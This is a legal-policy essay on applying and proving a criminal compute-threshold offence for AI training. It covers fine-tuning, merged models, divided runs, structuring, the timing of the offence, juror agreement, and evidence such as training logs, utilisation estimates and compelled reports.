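Suppose it is a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no connection with A, downloads them and fine-tunes the model with another 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Neither company has a licence.

Neither company is probably guilty under SB 53's wording. The count for the model appears to include both A's original run and B's fine-tuning. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and A stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, while B used only 1.5 × 10^25.

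The FRONTIER Act omits those words and covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using the required quantity of computing power. A prosecutor could argue that B trained a frontier model, since the count starts with the original run, no matter who carried it out. B could answer that it did not train the model with 10^26 operations, because A had performed most of those operations. Both readings are reasonable, so a court might well apply the rule of lenity and decide for B.

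Under the European Commission's indicative test, the second company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. B would have had to use more than 3 × 10^25 operations, twice what it used, so a criminal statute with the same test would not cover B.

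However, the guidelines have a fallback for a company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must compare its own compute with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A's model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so it would normally count as posing systemic risk. B's 1.5 × 10^25 operations would then be more than enough to make B responsible. If a criminal statute copied the fallback, B's guilt could depend on whether A had published its training figures.

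California's vetoed SB 1047 used fixed amounts. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. An earlier version described by the California Assembly had the same number of operations but no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos noticed that this rule applied only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A's model was below that threshold, so B's fine-tuning would apparently not have counted, however much compute B used. Their 15 per cent test would count it, because B added nearly 17 per cent.

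| Rule applied to the example | Result for the model | Who could be guilty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Probably nobody, since neither company used that much |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Arguably B |
| EU one-third test | B's share is too small | Nobody, unless B cannot know or estimate A's compute |
| SB 1047 | Fine-tuning apparently doesn't count | Nobody |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Above 10^26 | Probably B |

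A has the best defence under any of these rules because it finished below the threshold and had no control over what strangers did with the weights. Publishing the weights could make A an accomplice only if A intended to help someone commit the offence.

B is a more natural defendant, because its training took the model past 10^26. But a rule that simply adds A's operations to B's would also catch people who contributed very little compute. If A had stopped at 9.999 × 10^25, a student who fine-tuned the model with 2 × 10^22 operations would exceed the threshold. The statute could avoid this by requiring both a combined total above 10^26 and a minimum contribution from the defendant, such as 10^25 operations. B would still be guilty under this rule, but the student would not. A fixed minimum is better than a percentage because B can measure its own compute without knowing A's.

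### Merged models and models that run together

Developers can also combine finished models. The simplest kind of merging averages the weights of two models to produce a third, and usually works well only if both descend from the same starting model. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, trains two copies of it separately with another 2.5 × 10^25 each, and averages the results. Adding up all the training compute behind each copy gives 1.7 × 10^26 operations, but that counts the base model's training twice. Counting it once gives 1.1 × 10^26.

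Erben and colleagues recommend the second method for merging, though they note that the merged model's abilities do not grow in proportion to the compute. The European Commission also counts the compute used to train weights that a developer merges. SB 53 is harder to apply to merged models because it refers to "the original training run" as if there could be only one.

Averaging two sets of 400 billion weights takes less than 10^12 operations, a tiny fraction of a second's work for a modern AI chip. Under a pure addition rule, if two companies had published related models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, anyone who downloaded and averaged them could produce a model with a total above 10^26 almost at once. Requiring a minimum contribution from the defendant would exclude that person too, but would still cover a company that had trained the components itself.

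For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the component with the most compute. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25 operations, not 10^26. They accept that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators return to addition if that happens. A criminal court could not switch to addition retroactively, so it would be safer for the statute to add the components' compute from the start, at least when one developer trained them to be combined.

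An ensemble uses separate models together. For example, software might send each question to whichever of ten models is best at that subject, or pick the best of their answers. Erben and colleagues do not add up the compute of these models, because running them together does not change their weights. A prosecutor might still try to treat the ensemble as one model, since SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". The defence would reply that nobody trained the ensemble as a whole, and this is the better reading because the threshold applies to training.

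### Affiliates, cloud providers and divided runs

A parent company could have one subsidiary train a model to 6 × 10^25 operations and a second subsidiary continue training it to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add affiliates' revenue together in defining large developers but have no similar rule for compute. Prosecutors could still argue that the subsidiaries conspired, or that the parent caused them to do together what it could not lawfully do itself. A clearer statute would follow the European guidelines by counting training done on the developer's behalf, and would expressly name affiliates.

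Renting chips from several cloud companies should make no difference to the legal total. A customer who trains one model on three clouds has used the operations from all three, although each company has records only of its own share. The practical concern is compute structuring, or dividing training into parts so that each appears to fall below a threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a developer that splits a run into smaller workloads and runs them at the same time on different cloud services.

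Until recently, training one model across distant sites was technically difficult. In a common training method, several copies of a model learn from different parts of the data and repeatedly combine what they have learned. The copies usually have to exchange updates so often that they need very fast connections inside one data centre. Newer low-communication methods let each copy work alone for longer, often cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500. Chips in distant places can then work on the same model, in some cases over ordinary internet connections. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

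Developers have good reasons to divide training this way. A large run may need more electricity than one site can get. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centres. A statute that prohibited dividing training would punish developers for ordinary engineering decisions.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that decentralized training could make thresholds unworkable, since there may be many ways to divide 10^26 operations. The criticism is strongest against rules that rely on information available at a single data centre, such as a duty to check the identity of customers who rent enough chips for a large run. It is weaker against an offence based on the total compute used to train a model. Ten workloads of 1.1 × 10^25 operations that produce one set of weights still add up to 1.1 ×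 10^26, although dividing the work makes that total harder to discover.

Training without a central coordinator poses a harder legal problem. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for training of this kind, in which many people contribute chips, although no project had fully achieved it when they wrote. If 10,000 volunteers each contributed 1.1 × 10^22 operations, the model would exceed 10^26, but no volunteer would come close. The Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, but such a project would have no coordinator. Prosecutors would have to show that particular volunteers had agreed to build a model above the threshold.

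### How other crimes add up quantities

American criminal law has no general rule for adding quantities from separate acts. Congress has chosen different rules for different crimes, and each would give a different result if applied to training compute.

In *United States v. Winston* (1994), a federal appeals court held that judges could not add up drugs from separate violations to reach the weight for a mandatory minimum sentence. The statute set the minimum for "a violation" involving a given weight, so two sales of 30 grams each did not trigger a minimum that applied at 50 grams. Applied to compute, this reasoning would stop a prosecutor from adding up the compute for a company's unrelated models, but not for several runs on one model. Unlike a drug sale, a training run below the threshold is not a crime by itself, and it may be only one stage in making the model named in the charge.

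In *United States v. Pressley* (2006), however, another appeals court added the quantities from many drug sales because they were part of a conspiracy, which was a single offence. If company A and company B had agreed from the start to build one model together, a court could use the same reasoning to hold both responsible for all 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

The statute on stealing government property, 18 U.S.C. 641, goes further by adding up the value from every count on which the defendant is convicted in the same case. The maximum sentence is one year if the total is $1,000 or less and ten years if it is more. A compute statute on this pattern could add up ten models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each and treat the developer as having trained with 2 × 10^26. Adding makes sense for money, because ten thefts of $200 cost the government as much as one theft of $2,000. But ten weak models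 are not equivalent to one strong model, so adding up their compute would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

Under the computer-crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, some offences carry higher penalties if they cause losses of at least $5,000 within one year. Federal prosecutors can include losses from a related course of conduct that affected several computers. A similar rule would suit training divided among affiliates, but without the one-year limit, because a model keeps what it learned from earlier training. With that limit, a company could train a model to 9 × 10^25 operations, wait thirteen months and continue training it with the count restarted at zero.

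None of these three rules depends on why the defendant kept the amounts separate. The law on currency reporting does.

### Structuring with intent

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under 31 U.S.C. 5324, it is a crime to structure transactions to evade that requirement, for example by depositing $18,000 as two sums of $9,000. This is a crime even if the money is lawful and no single deposit exceeds $10,000.

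In the leading case, *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him that they would have to report a payment of more than $10,000, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than that amount. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty then applied only to people who acted "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people might keep deposits small for reasons other than crime, such as a fear that reports would attract burglars.

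Later that year, Congress gave structuring its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

A compute structuring offence could use the amended rule and punish anyone who divided a model's training, or arranged for others to divide it, for the purpose of avoiding the threshold. A company that used four data centres because it could not get enough electricity at one would lack that purpose. An email proposing four subsidiaries so that "none of them hits 10^26" would be strong evidence of a purpose to avoid the threshold.

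The offence would need a limit that currency law mostly does not need, because a developer that reads the statute and stops at 9.5 × 10^25 operations to avoid the threshold has obeyed the law. Prosecutors should therefore have to prove that the parts belonged to one model and that their combined total exceeded the threshold, or would have exceeded it under the defendant's plan.

With that limit, the new offence would often overlap with the main one. If the statute adds all the parts, a company that has finished its divided run is already guilty of training above the threshold. A structuring offence would be most useful where the counting rules leave something out. For example, four friendly companies might take turns fine-tuning A's model, using 9 × 10^24 operations each to stay below the minimum contribution of 10^25. A structuring offence would also suit customer checks by cloud companies,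 where, much as with bank reports, the aim of splitting the work is to prevent a report.

### When the crime is complete

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations over 90 days at a steady speed. The run would pass 10^26 operations on day 75. A legislature has to decide whether the company commits the offence when it plans the run, when it starts the run, or when the run passes 10^26.

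Laws that only impose duties tend to apply early. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered a developer that was "taking steps to initiate a training run". The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, notify if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep monitoring. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will exceed a threshold. That is a good time to require a notification, but too early to treat a serious crime as complete, because the company may still change its plans.

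SB 53 applies from the start of training, because it covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to reach the threshold. In a criminal statute, this wording would let investigators act as soon as training began. It would also make a company guilty of the full offence if it started a run, changed its mind and stopped at 2 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act also mentions initiating training, but not the developer's intent. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a defendant arrested early in the run could argue that no frontier model existed yet.

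The clearest solution is to make the main offence complete when the total passes the threshold, and to create a separate offence, with a lower maximum sentence, of starting an unlicensed run intending to take the total past it. Congress would have to write either this second offence or an attempt clause into the statute, because American federal law has no general crime of attempt. A company that stopped well short of the threshold would then face at most the lesser charge. The statute could also give a defence to a company that stopped voluntarily, to encourage others to do so.

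The moment the offence is completed matters most when training happens in stages. In the example of A and B, the combined total passes 10^26 two-thirds of the way through B's fine-tuning. If A made all the updates itself, it might pass the threshold years after the original run. The general five-year time limit for federal prosecutions would start then, not when A began training. Later updates would probably not restart it, because in *Toussie v. United States* (1970) the Supreme Court was reluctant to treat crimes as continuing unless Congress clearly intended it.

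Some of the operations may also predate the statute. Suppose A used 9 × 10^25 operations before the law took effect and the rest afterwards. The U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, but A could have avoided the offence by stopping. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia punish a man for continuing to possess alcohol that he had bought legally before a ban. A court might likewise count A's earlier operations, as long as the training that crossed the threshold happened after the law took effect. If the legislature wants earlier operations to count, it should say so expressly.

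### What jurors must agree on

When a total comes from several runs, jurors may agree that it exceeded the threshold but disagree about which runs to count. Suppose the prosecution proves a main run of 6 × 10^25 operations and offers evidence that two affiliates each contributed another 5 × 10^25. Six jurors are sure only of the first affiliate's contribution, and the other six are sure only of the second's. All twelve reach a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but they agree only on the main run.

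The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Richardson v. United States* (1999). Eddie Richardson led a Chicago gang that sold drugs, and prosecutors charged him with running a continuing criminal enterprise, which required a "series of violations" of drug law. The judge told the jurors that they had to agree that he had committed at least three violations, but not on which three. The Court held, six to three, that they had to agree on the particular violations, because each was an element of the crime. By contrast, jurors in a robbery case can convict even if they disagree about whether the robber threatened the victim with a knife or a gun, because the weapon is only a means of satisfying the element of force.

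A prosecutor would say that training runs are like the knife and the gun, because the element is a total above 10^26 and the runs are different ways of reaching it. The prosecutor could add that *Richardson* relied partly on the word "violations", while a run below the threshold is not itself a violation. This is a reasonable reading of a statute that mentions only the total. But the *Richardson* majority also worried that jurors might hide serious disagreement about what the defendant had done. That concern applies here because the jurors in the example are not unanimous about either affiliate's involvement.

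The statute could settle the matter by requiring jurors to agree on each run. The judge would give them a list of the alleged runs, and they would add up only the runs they all accepted. They would not have to agree on the exact number of operations in each. If some jurors put the total at 1.2 × 10^26 operations and others at 1.5 × 10^26, they would still agree that it exceeded 10^26.

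## Proving the total to a jury

Even when a statute specifies which operations and runs count, prosecutors still have to prove the total. A finished model contains no record of it, and the weights take up as much disk space after 10^26 operations as after 10^24. An expert therefore has to reconstruct the total from other evidence, and the defendant usually holds the best evidence.

### Training logs

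While a large model trains, software records how many tokens it has processed, how fast the chips are working and when the run stops and restarts. Engineers also save checkpoints and the settings for each stage. If the logs are complete, an expert can calculate the total compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, then check it against the record of chip use.

A cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a separate log for each chip. Jurors would probably see averages too, because Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 lets a party prove the content of voluminous records with a summary if the other side can examine the originals.

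Even unfalsified logs can be misleading. If a chip trains one model while it runs another model to answer users' questions, its utilisation figure combines the two jobs. In such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming that all the work used the shortest number format, which has the highest peak speed. They accept that this may overstate the total, which makes the rule unsuitable for a criminal trial.

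A company could also delete or edit its logs. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is itself a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and jurors may infer that the missing files were damaging. But they couldn't work out the compute total from the files' absence, so investigators would have to look for copies in backups, internal messages and progress reports, or find an engineer willing to testify about the run.

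### From chips to operations

If the logs of tokens and parameters are missing, an expert can estimate the total from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves. The European Commission's guidelines accept this method, and Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation because it doesn't require companies to disclose a model's design.

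Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster would perform 2.56 × 10^26 operations at full speed. The total would be 9.7 × 10^25 at 38 per cent utilisation and 1.03 × 10^26 at 40 per cent, passing 10^26 at about 39 per cent.

Comparing the run with a well-documented one would not show whether the total exceeded the threshold. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent on up to about 16,000 H100s, and applying that range to the run gives totals on both sides of the threshold.

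| Assumption about the 100 days | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 38% utilisation throughout | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% utilisation throughout | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 43% utilisation throughout | 1.10 × 10^26 |
| 40% utilisation, but 10 days lost to interruptions | 9.2 × 10^25 |

Engineers often measure utilisation while training is running smoothly. An expert who applied that figure to every calendar day could overstate the total by several per cent if the training had interruptions like Llama 3's. Meta's training speed also varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because the chips slowed in the midday heat. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company in the example is only 2.5 per cent above the threshold, so measurements taken only at night could overstate the total by much of that margin.

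Experts can also use the wrong peak speed. Nvidia advertises a second speed, twice as high, for calculations that skip certain zeros, and using it would double the total. Experts must also multiply the utilisation figure by the same speed it was calculated from. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, H100s averaged 558 trillion operations a second each. That was 56 per cent of the theoretical peak, but 70 per cent of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook lists as achievable. Multiplying 70 per cent by the theoretical peak would overstate the total by about a quarter.

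The same training run can have two correct utilisation figures. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, cites a run on 6,144 Google chips with 57.8 per cent hardware utilisation and 46.2 per cent model utilisation. The higher figure includes operations spent recomputing values. If the statute excludes those operations, an expert who used the higher figure would overstate the total by 25 per cent.

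### Cloud, chip and electricity records

A cloud company's bills show how many chips a customer rented, what kind and for how long. The company usually has no reason to falsify them, though it may belong to the same corporate group as the developer or depend on the developer for business. Logs from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, can also show which job ran where and when. If the developer runs its own data centre, it holds both sets of records itself.

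Bills give only an upper limit, because a customer may leave rented chips idle or use them for several models. In the example, they would show that the company could have performed as many as 2.56 × 10^26 operations, but the prosecution would still need evidence that utilisation exceeded 39 per cent. It is easier to clear a defendant with bills, since a company that had only 10,000 H100s for 100 days could not have reached 10^26 operations with 16-bit arithmetic, even at full speed.

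Patterns of power use and network traffic can help identify training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their workloads. Training divided among several clouds is also harder to recognise. Many of the cloud companies' records would be abroad for European prosecutors, since about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe.

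Purchase records and electricity meters are weaker evidence, but useful if the logs have disappeared. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this formula for the power that a training cluster draws:

power = building overhead × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

The building overhead covers cooling and similar uses, and the server overhead covers the equipment around the chips. For the 30,000 H100s, Epoch AI's 2025 values give 1.08 × 1.82 × 700 watts × 30,000, or about 41 megawatts, which is 99 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. Prosecutors could therefore use a power company's meter readings to rebut a developer's claim that it had only 5,000 chips running.

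The meter could not show whether the run used 9.7 × 10^25 operations or 1.03 × 10^26. The formula estimates peak power, but a real cluster's consumption varies with its workload. A data centre may also run climate models or serve customers on the same supply. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training, so an expert would struggle to give the court an error rate.

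### Outside estimates

Epoch AI uses much the same calculations, but often has to guess the inputs. It labels its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", with 90 per cent intervals that put the true figure within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. A Confident estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^26, and a Likely one 10^27, for the whole interval to lie above a threshold of 10^26.

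GPT-4 shows how wide these ranges can be. Epoch AI classes its estimate of the model's training compute as Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and a factor of 31 in either direction gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. This is precise enough for studying trends across hundreds of models, but it would not show whether a particular developer had exceeded 10^26 operations.

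When Epoch AI knows little about a model's training, it may estimate the compute from the model's test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known training compute, then finds how much compute would produce the new model's scores. A defendant could answer that its engineers had found a more efficient training method, which is often why a company's model does well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use. Those totals cover research, training and serving customers, so they don't show how much went into one model.

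Outside estimates are most useful at the start of a case. They can help investigators decide which developer to question, and together with other evidence they might support a search warrant for the logs.

### What a 30 per cent margin can tell a jury

The European guidelines let providers choose how to estimate training compute as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. The Commission explains that precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. Providers must still document their assumptions and the uncertainties.

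If the true total could be as much as 30 per cent below the estimate, the estimate must exceed 10^26 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^26, to show that the total exceeded 10^26. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 would be consistent with a true total of 8.4 × 10^25.

The 30 per cent is the largest error the Commission will tolerate in a report, so a prosecutor can't treat it as a measure of reasonable doubt. The guidelines don't attach a probability to it or specify how likely the true total is to fall near the bottom of the range rather than the middle. Many reports will be more accurate than the limit requires. A company with good logs might know its total to within 2 per cent, in which case a reported 1.2 × 10^26 would be convincing evidence that it crossed the threshold. Another company might report 1.5 × 10^26 when its true total was half that, because it mistakenly used twice the correct peak speed.

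An expert would do better to estimate the error from the evidence in the case. Suppose the chip count and the running time each have a standard error of 1 per cent, and utilisation has one of 5 per cent. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is approximately:

√(1² + 1² + 5²) ≈ 5.2 per cent

If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate of 1.03 × 10^26 would leave roughly a 3 in 10 chance that the true total was below the threshold, and an estimate of 1.14 × 10^26 would leave about a 1 in 100 chance. The calculation covers only errors the expert has recognised, so jurors would also need to hear why the peak speed and the counting method were correct.

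### Breath tests near the limit

American courts have disagreed about what to do when a measurement reaches a criminal limit but the true value could be below it. In *State v. Bjornsen* (1978), a Nebraska driver's blood sample tested at exactly 0.10 per cent alcohol, the legal limit. The chemist admitted that the true level could have been lower. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that if a case depends on the test alone, the result must reach the limit after allowing for error.

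Hawaii's appeals court followed that decision in *State v. Boehmer* (1980). Two drivers had readings of 0.11 and 0.10 per cent on a machine with a margin of error of 0.0165 percentage points, so their true levels could have been as low as 0.0935 and 0.0835 per cent. State law presumed that a driver at 0.10 per cent was under the influence, but the court held that prosecutors had not proved the level needed for the presumption. Under the same approach, the whole error range of a compute estimate would have to lie above 10^26 unless other evidence helped prove that the total passed the threshold.

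Washington is more favourable to prosecutors. In *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division* (2013), drivers argued that a breath result was misleading unless prosecutors also gave its confidence interval. The Washington Court of Appeals refused to exclude results without one automatically and left it to defendants to present evidence of uncertainty.

In the court's example, an average reading of 0.1505, just above the 0.15 limit for a heavier penalty, had a 99 per cent interval of 0.1387 to 0.1608. The midpoint of that interval is slightly below 0.15, so if the errors are symmetrical, the driver was about as likely to be under the limit as over it.

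The Nebraska and Washington decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Nebraska's court decided whether a result was enough to convict and Washington's decided whether a jury could hear it. A judge could likewise admit an estimate of 1.03 × 10^26 operations that had no error range, and the jury could still acquit because the estimate was too close to the threshold.

Other courts have accepted results without a separate allowance for error. The New Mexico Court of Appeals rejected two drivers' argument that their results were unreliable because nobody had calculated the uncertainty. In *State of Minnesota v. Daniel Patrick Brazil* (2017), a driver argued that his breath result was only circumstantial evidence of his alcohol level. The Minnesota Court of Appeals treated it as direct evidence and upheld his conviction.

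After Alaska's supreme court required officials to account for the error in breath-testing machines, the legislature provided in the Alaska Statutes that a result from a properly calibrated, approved instrument is "not affected by the instrument's working tolerance". Clark (2013), in *The Right to Challenge the Accuracy of Breath Test Results*, criticises the provision because it appears to stop drivers from arguing that their test results are uncertain. If a compute statute made an approved estimate conclusive in the same way, people could be found guilty of a much more serious crime based on a figure known to be imprecise.

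Breath tests also have safeguards that compute estimates lack. The Minnesota Court of Appeals held in the civil case *Derek Alexander Knapp v. Commissioner of Public Safety* (2025) that officials could establish a basis for admitting a result by showing that a certified operator gave the test and the machine passed its diagnostic checks. The Intermediate Court of Appeals of Hawaii (2021) also described a requirement to show that the machine was accurate. No authority has approved an instrument or certified operators for measuring training compute.

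Prosecutors could reduce the problem by charging only clear cases. In England and Wales, the drink-drive limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but police generally don't charge drivers below 40. A similar policy for compute might limit prosecution to estimates above 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It would spare developers just over the threshold without changing the offence, though a later government could abandon the policy.

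### Weighing a sample

Drug cases raise a related problem, because chemists often test only part of what police seize. In *Gabriel v. State* (1995), the highest criminal court in Texas let a jury conclude that 54 similar bags contained cocaine although a chemist had tested only five. The Illinois Supreme Court was stricter in *People v. Jones* (1996), where prosecutors had to prove that the defendant possessed at least one gram of cocaine. A chemist had tested only two of the defendant's five packets, which together weighed less than a gram. The court would not let the jury assume that the other three also contained cocaine.

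An expert could measure training compute by sampling, using software called a profiler to count the operations in a few training steps and then multiplying by the number of steps in the logs. Steps within one stage of training are nearly identical, much like the bags in *Gabriel*, but a run can have several stages. Meta increased the number of tokens in each step of Llama 3's training from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million, and later lengthened the training passages in six stages. An expert who sampled only the last stage and multiplied by all the steps would badly overstate the total. The *Jones* approach is safer because it would require a sample from each stage.

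*United States v. Shonubi* (1997) shows the risk of relying on data about other people. Charles Shonubi arrived at a New York airport after swallowing 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist weighed the contents of four and estimated the total at 427.4 grams. The trial judge accepted that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips and estimated how much he carried on them partly from records of other smugglers. A federal appeals court rejected the estimate for the earlier trips because it required specific evidence about them, even under the lower standard of proof used in sentencing. An estimate of a developer's compute based on other companies' test scores has the same weakness.

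### Admitting the evidence

A company's logs are relatively easy to use against it. Under the federal rules of evidence, an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of their job isn't hearsay when prosecutors offer it against the employer. Prosecutors can also introduce records under the business records exception if someone made them at the time of the events they record, as part of the company's regular activity, and they appear trustworthy. This lets prosecutors use a cloud company's bills against the developer, or a developer's logs against one of its executives.

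A log entry that software creates automatically may not be hearsay, because no person made a statement. In *United States v. Lamons* (2008), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a phone company's automatically generated call data in a prosecution over a bomb threat. Prosecutors would still have to show that the logging system worked properly.

Prosecutors need an expert witness to present an estimate based on the logs. Under Federal Rule 702, they must show that the expert more likely than not used sufficient data and applied reliable methods reliably to the facts. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether specialists accept it. The hardware formula should pass if the expert has good figures for utilisation and time. An estimate with a 31-fold range would probably fail as proof that a total exceeded 10^26, because it would barely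 help the jury to decide.

Investigators may also use AI to search millions of log entries and calculate a total. Proposed Federal Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, but would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary took comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. In the meantime, prosecutors would be wise to call a witness who can explain how the software calculated the total.

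Defendants may object to the software itself. Minnesota drivers obtained the source code of a breath-testing machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, and challenged results across the state over alleged defects, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In 2012, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the defects did not make the alcohol readings unreliable. A developer accused of crossing a compute threshold would have the skills to challenge the prosecution's profiler in a similar way.

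### Cross-examining the analyst

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that seized powder was cocaine and how much it weighed. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the certificates were testimony, so the defendant was entitled to question the analysts. The Court distinguished the certificates from ordinary business records, which people make to run an organisation.

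A cloud company's employee could therefore certify that a file is a true copy of the billing records without coming to court. But if an engineer at the company analysed those records for the FBI and wrote that the customer had used 1.03 × 10^26 operations, the prosecution would normally have to call the engineer as a witness.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) makes it harder for prosecutors to call a substitute expert in place of the analyst who did the work. The analyst who had tested Smith's suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so another expert testified from her notes and report. The Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them for their truth. It sent the case back for a state court to decide whether the notes were testimonial. In a compute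 trial, an expert could not simply repeat a colleague's forensic measurement of utilisation. The expert would have to recalculate it from the raw logs, or the prosecution would have to call the colleague to testify.

### Compelled reports

A regulator may already have a report in which the developer admits that its total exceeded the threshold. American companies can't withhold such reports by claiming self-incrimination, because the Fifth Amendment privilege belongs only to individuals. Prosecutors could use the company's figure against it, along with the method and assumptions it had to document.

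An employee who keeps the records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee personally. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a man who owned all the shares in two companies and had to produce their records. Prosecutors can use the contents of the records against the person who produced them, but can't tell the jury that he produced them.

A developer working without a company has more protection. James Marchetti had not registered as a gambler or paid a federal gambling tax at a time when nearly every state prohibited most gambling. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld, without a majority opinion, a California law requiring drivers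 involved in accidents to stop and give their names. Four justices stressed that the law applied to drivers generally and that most accidents involve no crime.

A compute report could resemble the one in *Marchetti* or the one in *Byers*, depending on who had to file it. If only unlicensed developers above 10^26 operations had to report, and unlicensed training above that figure was a crime, each report would amount to a confession, and an individual could rely on *Marchetti*. If every developer above 10^25 had to report, most would be acting lawfully, and the duty would be more like the one in *Byers*. The difference matters little for the largest models, because companies train them and have no privilege against self-incrimination, but it could protect a lone developer who continued training a published model.

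European law gives companies somewhat more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that competition investigators could demand a company's documents but could not compel answers that admitted an infringement. *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) limits the use of compelled answers against individuals. The European Court of Human Rights found that Ernest Saunders, the former head of Guinness, had an unfair fraud trial because prosecutors used answers that inspectors had forced him to give. The court said this protection does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. Existing training logs would fit that exception more easily than an executive's answers about the total.

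### Auditing methods

Research on auditing could give prosecutors better evidence than a company's own figures. In their chapter on verification, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate of training compute based on chips with one based on the model's size and training data. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that a developer had not complied. Smaller differences prove little, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. A company could also falsify the inputs to both estimates so that they agreed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't reliably detect fraud without direct access to the hardware.

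Proof-of-training-data methods would check the training process itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer supplies the data, code and a series of checkpoints, and a verifier repeats selected parts of the training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. The verifier also checks whether the model has memorised recent data in the expected way. A developer that left a month of training out of this record would have to fabricate a shorter training history that ended in the same weights and still passed these tests.

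In a criminal investigation, the developer might refuse to cooperate. Investigators who seized the files could repeat parts of the run, but in the example, repeating even 1 per cent of it would occupy 30,000 chips for a day. Choi and colleagues tested their method on models far smaller than those trained with about 10^26 operations. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature verification methods.

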